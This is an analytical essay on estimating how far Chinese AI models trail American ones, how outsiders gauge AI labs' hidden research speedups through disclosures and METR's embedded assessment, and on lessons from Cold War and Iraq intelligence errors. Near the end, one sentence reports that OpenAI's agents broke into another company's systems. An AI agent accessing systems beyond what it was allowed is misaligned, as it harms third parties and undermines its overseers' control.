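Huawei makes Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's, and the export controls made it China's main hope for a domestic supply. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). He also warned against complacency because China was investing heavily.

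Private estimates were much higher. TechNode (2025) reported that an analyst at Mizuho Securities expected Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025, although only about 30 percent of the chips produced for the newest model, the 910C, were usable. TrendForce cited an official estimate of 200,000 alongside a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000.

Different units could explain some of the difference. A 910C contains two of the processors, or dies, used in the older 910B. If the officials were counting 910Cs, their figure of 200,000 allowed for 400,000 dies. Even then, the figures would differ by at least a factor of two.

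Stockpiled dies may account for the rest. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei relied through 2024 and 2025 on dies it had stockpiled from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and that its output would otherwise have been much lower. If so, an official who correctly estimated what Chinese factories could make would still have underestimated how many chips Huawei could deliver. As an estimate of supply, 200,000 was probably too low, but Huawei does not publish a count that would show by how much.

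The difference between estimates of 200,000 and 800,000 Huawei chips hardly matters when comparing China's output with Nvidia's. CFR calculated that even 800,000 would have about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. With 200,000, the share would be a little over 1 percent. But a single developer needs far less than Nvidia's whole output. DeepSeek trained V3 on a number of chips equal to about 1 percent of the low estimate.

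### Measuring the lag in months

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it. They usually express the result as a lag, the time since an American model first reached the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model, is a forecast and much less certain.

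Testers need a way to combine easy and hard tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows one from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of success is:

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

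In April 2026 CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On a well-known set of public science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train for public tests, even without meaning to, and a test can't show how far apart two models are when both get nearly everything right.

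Percentage gaps also vary with the test used, which is a reason to distrust them. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percent on the science questions and by 44 percent on the programming test.

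CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and other testers have also found a lag of months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking skill in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two Chinese ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

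### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tests. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) described surprise in Washington and Silicon Valley at how small the gap had become.

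A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a different conclusion. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and K3 in none.

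These were only hacking tests, and K3 was stronger at ordinary programming. The analyst scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's general index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from short programming problems and work as an agent, and K3 did well at both. Epoch's index weights difficult tasks more heavily, and K3 did poorly on its hardest mathematics.

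The same thing happened that autumn. In October, Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By December 4 it was 11 to 12 points below the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A lead or tie measured in the week of a model's release may last only until a competitor's next release.

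| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
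| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The lag probably shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, since UK AISI used the same kind of test throughout, but it is harder to say by how much. When the leading models are improving quickly, a large difference in ability can look like a short delay. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average, and eight points lower on its scale. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

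### Two forecasts that failed

In 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. A reporter for Fortune (2024) agreed after visiting a Shanghai AI show, where an image program asked for a cute baby boy produced one with bright fuchsia skin. By Epoch's measure, the lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. Tsai was too pessimistic even though Alibaba owned an AI developer, perhaps because he knew little about his competitors' work. The reporter judged the country by a trade show, but the lag depends on its best laboratory.

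Some forecasters then made the opposite error and overestimated China's progress. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would likely match American models that year. In December, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index, a score OpenAI had reached in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. CAISI had found in November that Moonshot's latest model, then China's best, trailed the leading American models. RAND's forecast looks more accurate by Stanford's measure, which put the gap at 2.7 percent, and the paper's main argument, that the United States had far more computing power, was correct.

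### Rented chips and copied answers

A count of the chips in China misses those that Chinese companies use elsewhere. For most of this period, American rules controlled where chips could be shipped, so a company in Beijing could still rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center. Official figures also leave out smuggled chips. Both omissions make estimates of Chinese computing power too low.

Chinese developers can also save computing power by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CFR describes companies sending a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and using the replies as training data. The three leading American developers and the White House have accused China of doing this on a massive scale. K3's replies often identify it as Anthropic's Claude, which may be a sign of distillation but could also result from training on internet text.

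The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for attack code, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

What the lag means depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. A company that depends on copying may always be five months behind, however fast the leader moves. If the leader stopped, that company would catch up and then slow down sharply, while one that didn't depend on copying would overtake the leader. Until then, the measured lag would look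 the same for both. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may grow to up to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would partly test how much Chinese developers depend on the United States.

### Chips compared with uranium

Analysts have counted chips to estimate Chinese AI, much as earlier analysts used uranium to estimate the Soviet bomb, with similar results. Chip counts have been a reasonable guide to quantity. Chinese developers have had less computing power, and since 2023 no Chinese model has led Epoch's index. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is some evidence that export controls slowed Chinese companies, but nobody can observe how the companies would have done without the controls.

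The chip count was a poor guide to the quality of the best Chinese model, and people who relied on it usually underestimated that model. A shortage limits quantity more than it delays the first success, as with uranium and the first Soviet bomb. A company with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, but it may still have enough to train one excellent model. A count of Chinese factory output also omits Huawei's Taiwanese-made dies, much as the ore estimates omitted deposits that analysts didn't know about.

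Chips are a worse proxy than uranium in that the computing power behind a given level of AI ability varies greatly, whereas a bomb of a given design contains a fixed amount of plutonium. Epoch estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. In early 2025 the two models scored 139 and 137, a difference within the margin of error.

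Outsiders can test a Chinese model on the day of its release and correct a bad estimate within weeks, whereas the analysts of the 1940s had nothing to test until the bomb went off. But outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's staff were using a version of its Mythos Preview model by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A lag calculated from release dates leaves out those weeks.

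## Judging an AI company's hidden research speedup from outside, 2025–2026

A company's unreleased models may already be helping to build the next ones. How much they speed up that work is the company's internal research speedup, and in 2026 outsiders had several figures that seemed to bear on it. The figures ranged from AI making work at Anthropic slightly less than 2 times as fast to 12 times as fast. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

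### What counts as a speedup

People use at least four quantities as signs of a speedup: the share of a company's code that AI writes, the share of tasks AI completes without help, the hours it saves, and how much faster the company's models are improving. One can rise a lot while another barely moves. If AI writes 90 percent of the code but engineers spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, the research finishes no sooner. If AI saves a researcher ten hours a week and she spends them polishing charts, the research doesn't benefit.

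Suppose that researchers spend 40 percent of their time coding and 60 percent on everything else, such as choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. AI then makes coding five times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 60 + 40/5 = 68 days, so the work goes 100/68, or about 1.5, times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of only 1.7. In general, if coding is a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the speedup is:

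1 / [(1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*]

This assumes researchers do the same work as before. In practice, they write more code when coding takes less time, for example to test ideas they would once have skipped. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula when more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. If research output is (code)^0.4 × (other work)^0.6, five times as much code raises output by 5^0.4, or about 1.9 times. The same tool gives a speedup of 1.5 or 1.9 depending on how well extra code can substitute for extra thinking, which nobody has measured.

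Faster researchers also have to share a limited number of computers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the effect on a company's overall progress with a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' own speedup to the power of 0.55. If they work 1.5 times as fast, the company progresses about 1.25 times as fast. By this rule, the fivefold gain in coding speeds up overall progress, which is what outsiders care about, by only about 25%.

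### What OpenAI disclosed

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, and an agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

This measures effort, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who starts four agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix has used four agents' time to fix one bug. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than such numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Each of its researchers was running more experiments than ever, but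 OpenAI also had many more computers for them to use.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still needed a lot of direction. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

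In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements. Its agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in those measurements the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

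The success rate depends on which tasks researchers give agents as well as on how good the agents are, so a rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't necessarily mean that agents became twice as good. Suppose that researchers delegated only training-run checks and this kind of coding, and that agents never improved at either. If checks rose from 40 to 70 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from about 47 to 63 percent. OpenAI had reported in September that monitoring runs was one of the uses that had grown most since January, so a shift in tasks may explain part of the increase. But if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder problems, the rate would understate the improvement.

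### What Anthropic disclosed

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

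Kwa tried to estimate the effect of producing eight times as much code. If coding is half of a researcher's work, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that researchers would get 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much done. By Greenblatt's rule, overall progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast. But Kwa acknowledges that AI may use more lines to do the same job and that code that is easy to produce is often barely useful. One colleague suggested that the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times than eight. At 2.5 times, researchers would get 1.6 times as much done, and overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast. Both calculations start from the same published figure, but the first gives a speedup of about 80%, more than twice the 30% in the second.

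Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a different measure, which the company reported in September. The 26 percent figure depends on a judgment about who is leading, unlike a count of lines of code.

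The closest thing to an official estimate of the speedup came in Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The American government made a similar change in October 2002, when it removed expressions of doubt from the public version of its Iraq estimate.

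| Company and date | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Staff estimate of their own output, compared with no AI | 4 times (median) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of new code written by Claude | More than 80 percent |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Speedup of its research as a whole (private report) | Just below 2 |
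| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26 percent |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff estimate of their own speed, in informal polls | 12 times (average) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 46 percent |

### How well people judge their own speedup

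The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

That result describes tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. AI now seemed to cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original ten and by 4 percent for the others, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without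 AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay than in the first trial probably made these problems worse.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. These developers could apparently predict, at least partly, where AI would help. But a trial that loses the tasks with the largest gains can't set an upper limit on those gains.

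From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work they got done). The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Value can increase less than speed because people do more of the tasks that AI makes easy, many of which weren't worth doing before.

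The survey had a low response rate and did not use a random sample, and even the value answers may be too high. Seven respondents reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

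There is good reason to doubt Anthropic's staff polls. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey was of little use as evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure and calls the evidence about the speedup extremely limited. By Greenblatt's rule, staff who worked four times as fast would have made overall progress about 2.1 times as fast, yet in April Anthropic had described the effect of AI as "well short of" a doubling. At least one of the poll, the rule and the company's estimate must be wrong.

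Some well-informed outsiders seem to have made the opposite error and underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. When METR looked inside Anthropic that autumn, its best guess was about two times. METR did not rule out a figure near 1.3, in which case Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

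### What outsiders can observe

Released models are the most obvious evidence because anyone can test them, but progress can accelerate without any help from AI in the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI was doing little research on its own. An analyst who used test scores to detect a research speedup would have reported it two years early.

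Releases can also hide a real acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. This became much harder to argue once METR included models that Anthropic had used internally but not released. The gap between public and internal models may widen. In an interview study published in 2026, 17 of 25 AI researchers expected companies or governments to keep the strongest systems for internal use.

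Outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity from its data centers and purchases, but not how the company uses it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the share of chips devoted to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the training work that OpenAI analyzed. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other projects, so total chip use hardly changed. An observer monitoring the building's power supply would have missed the shift.

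Hiring is easier to track, but it is ambiguous evidence of a speedup. A company whose AI does much of the work might hire fewer people, or it might hire more because each one can now direct a team of agents. Hiring also speeds up research by itself, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest reason for the company's acceleration.

Revenue is a similarly unreliable sign of a speedup. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

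Staff accounts are most useful when they are specific. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. This explains how AI could speed up research, and others could confirm or deny it, whereas a statement that everything is ten times faster gives them nothing to check.

Some outsiders have looked at the code itself. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to write the same code without AI. It treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

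### The evaluators inside the companies

Because so little of this evidence is decisive, the most informative estimate so far came from outsiders to whom a company gave internal access. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the dates when most employees had received each model, and figures on computing, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later.

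Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

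METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test tasks was distributed, and other assumptions that fit the data about equally well gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations: earlier Anthropic models may have scored lower than they deserved, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like acceleration.

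AI would account for only part of a true doubling in pace. Hiring and new methods also contributed, and METR thought these other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in computing for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, so if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI's share would take it from 1 to 1.8. Anthropic's staff already had AI coding tools by 2025, so a ratio between the two periods also leaves out whatever AI was contributing in the first.

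Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR listed the subjects of the missing evidence, which included measures of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. The public has to take most of this finding on trust, although it is one of the conclusions that matter most for the future.

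METR's access had other limits. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

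The arrangement is becoming more regular. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access like that of the company's own risk staff. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had such access, and that it could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The OpenAI figures above are the company's own.

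### Whether the old causes of error apply

American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, partly because they used their own program as a template. Outsiders judging AI companies also reason from their own experience, mostly with weaker models and much less computing power than the companies' researchers have, which pushes their estimates too low. The 19 percent slowdown from early 2025 is an especially outdated basis for an estimate. Experience can also push estimates too high, if a programmer who feels three times faster assumes that a whole company must be too, but polls suggest this mistake is more common among people inside the companies.

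Analysts in the 1940s could count uranium, and they wrongly treated the count as a limit on what the Soviets could do. Outsiders can now count lines of code, agent-workdays and spending on AI. In OpenAI's November figures, the median researcher there was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. These numbers grow much faster than research does, so anyone who uses them to measure progress will overestimate it. Chip counts led outsiders to underestimate the best Chinese models, and would probably lead them to underestimate a hidden research speedup too. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing, so an observer who counted only chips would have missed it.

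Anthropic's redactions should hardly change anyone's estimate of its speedup. Methods that speed up research are valuable to competitors whether the speedup is a factor of 1.3 or 3, so Anthropic would have reason to redact them in either case. Treating the redactions as a sign that the truth is alarming pushes estimates too high, and repeats the mistake of analysts who took the absence of evidence in Iraq as proof of successful hiding. METR's statement that the redacted evidence supports its conclusions deserves more weight, because METR saw that evidence. Assuming that a company with nothing to report has no speedup pushes estimates too low. Analysts made a similar mistake in 1949 when they discounted a graphite reactor because they had seen no pure graphite.

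Relying on one unverified source is a serious danger here. Between November 5 and November 10, Lorica, Mowshowitz, Brinsa and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) all reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast, but all four were describing the same assessment. Other estimates that seem to agree, such as Kwa's and an extrapolation by Todd that Mowshowitz quotes, also start from figures Anthropic published. In 2002, analysts thought several sources supported Curveball's story, when nearly all of it came from him.

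METR is a far better source than Curveball was. It described its methods, disclosed a conflict of interest and explained how it might be wrong. But it depended on Anthropic for its data, and Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. A high figure supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and may impress investors, while a low one keeps the company below the thresholds in its own safety rules. OpenAI's incentives are similarly mixed. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for a slowdown on the same weekend that it published its figures. In the one case that outsiders can check, Anthropic leaned toward a low figure. Its public risk report sounded more confident than its private one that the speedup was below two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated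 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

Analysts who didn't know what a government wanted often relied on what it could do, and so predicted bombs that were never built. AI companies are more open about their aims. OpenAI, for example, has said it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The nearest equivalent error is to infer what a model is doing for a company's research from what it can do in a test, which makes estimates too high. Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. That result doesn't show how often Anthropic's researchers face such a well-defined problem, or whether the company has the computers to spare. A company may also choose not to use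 what it has. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems.

People who judge by public models and their own experience are more likely to underestimate the speedup, while those who judge by staff polls, code and agent hours are more likely to overestimate it. Simply raising or lowering every estimate therefore won't correct these errors.

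### What has no counterpart in the earlier cases

A research speedup is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has a working bomb or doesn't. An estimate of 2 is badly wrong if the true factor is 1.1 but quite good if it is 1.8. Reporting only whether the speedup has passed a threshold hides how large it is. Anthropic could truthfully describe an estimate just below two as "not yet" a factor of two, but an outsider who heard only that wording might have pictured 1.3. METR thought that calling it roughly two would have been more informative.

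Outsiders also have no equivalent of a nuclear test to settle the question. In September 1949, a filter paper on an aircraft settled within weeks a years-long argument about the Soviet bomb. When an AI company releases a model, outsiders can find out how good it is, but not how long it would have taken to build without AI. A company could have a large speedup while its models improve at the old pace, because the research problems have become harder. Two careful analysts could still disagree in 2036 about the speedup of 2026, even with every 2026 model available to test.

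Finally, the company may not know the answer. Iraq's managers misled Saddam Hussein about the calutrons, but the engineers' monthly reports contained the true output. No such record exists for a speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote after METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Even a spy who copied all of the company's files would get only its guesses. Anthropic could learn more by having some teams work without AI for a few months, but those teams would make much less progress, and METR's second trial suggests that many of the researchers would refuse.

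## The cost of guessing too low and of guessing too high

Outsiders may never find out how large a company's research speedup was in 2026, but governments and competitors will act on their guesses anyway. A wrong guess does harm through those actions, so two errors of the same size can have very different consequences, as some of the historical errors did.

### What followed the historical errors

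On January 31, 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work to proceed on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had been pressing for it since October, while the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program. At the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. His advisers said yes, and he concluded that the United States had no choice. The Americans tested their first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviets tested one in 1953.

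The CIA's mistaken forecast probably affected the mood and timing of that decision more than its outcome. The same people would have had much the same argument after a Soviet test in 1953, and Soviet physicists had started studying the hydrogen bomb before 1949. A correct forecast in 1947 might have mattered more. It would have strengthened the case for international control of atomic energy while the Americans still had a monopoly to bargain with, although Moscow had already resisted the main American proposal.

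The mistaken belief in a missile gap probably explains only part of the American missile build-up. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the build-up to more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965 to the belief that the Soviets were ahead. But by the paper's own figures, the United States had only 40 missiles when it discovered its mistake in 1961, so most of the build-up came later. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, did speed up missile programs in early 1961, before satellite photographs settled the matter. On the account Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave in a 1967 speech, uncertainty about future Soviet forces did more to determine the final size of the American force than the mistaken count. He said the United States had needed to insure against what the Soviets could build, and would have built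 less if it had known their plans.

The overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs preceded the 2003 invasion. Iraq Body Count's *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* lists between 187,499 and 211,046 civilian deaths from violence, and about 300,000 violent deaths including combatants. These figures include only publicly recorded deaths, so the true number is probably higher. Army Times (2023) reported an estimate by Brown University's Costs of War project that the wars in Iraq and Syria together had killed half a million people and would cost the United States $2.89 trillion by 2050, including care for veterans. The project's overview, *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), gives a total of $8 trillion, but this also covers Afghanistan and other operations.

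Not all of this was due to the October 2002 estimate. The Bush administration was preparing for a possible war before anyone asked for the estimate. In May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told *Vanity Fair* that officials had settled on weapons as the main argument because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. If the estimate had been the administration's only reason for going to war, it would have had a strong reason to wait and see whether the estimate was true.

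Still, the war would have been much harder to sell to Congress, the public and the British without the intelligence, so the estimate was probably necessary to the case for war even though it wasn't the original motive. The estimate also did damage that the totals don't include. In early 2022, some European governments doubted accurate American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

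Exaggerated forecasts have also done some good. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, far more than there have ever been. Such fears helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and after India's test in 1974 the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on export limits. China's actual test in 1964 and both superpowers' desire to keep the bomb out of West German hands also contributed. Still, the high forecasts pushed governments toward inspections and export rules that most countries could accept.

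American officials overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons for much longer than they overestimated Iraq's arsenal, but the longer error did far less harm because governments responded to it with a treaty instead of an invasion.

### A rule for acting on an uncertain estimate

A simple rule shows how the choice of response should affect how sure a government needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a rival has a secret program. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse off the government is if it acts and there is no program. Let *M* be the cost of a missed program, meaning how much worse off it is if it does nothing and there is one. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and doing nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. The government should act if the second is larger, which happens when:

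*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a secret program in Ruritania would do 80 units of harm to its neighbor. A war would do the neighbor 60 units of harm and would certainly end the program. If there is no program, the war does 60 units of harm for no benefit, so *A* is 60. If there is one, doing nothing leads to 80 units of harm instead of 60, so *M* is 20. The neighbor should go to war only if it is more than 60/80, or 75 percent, sure that the program exists.

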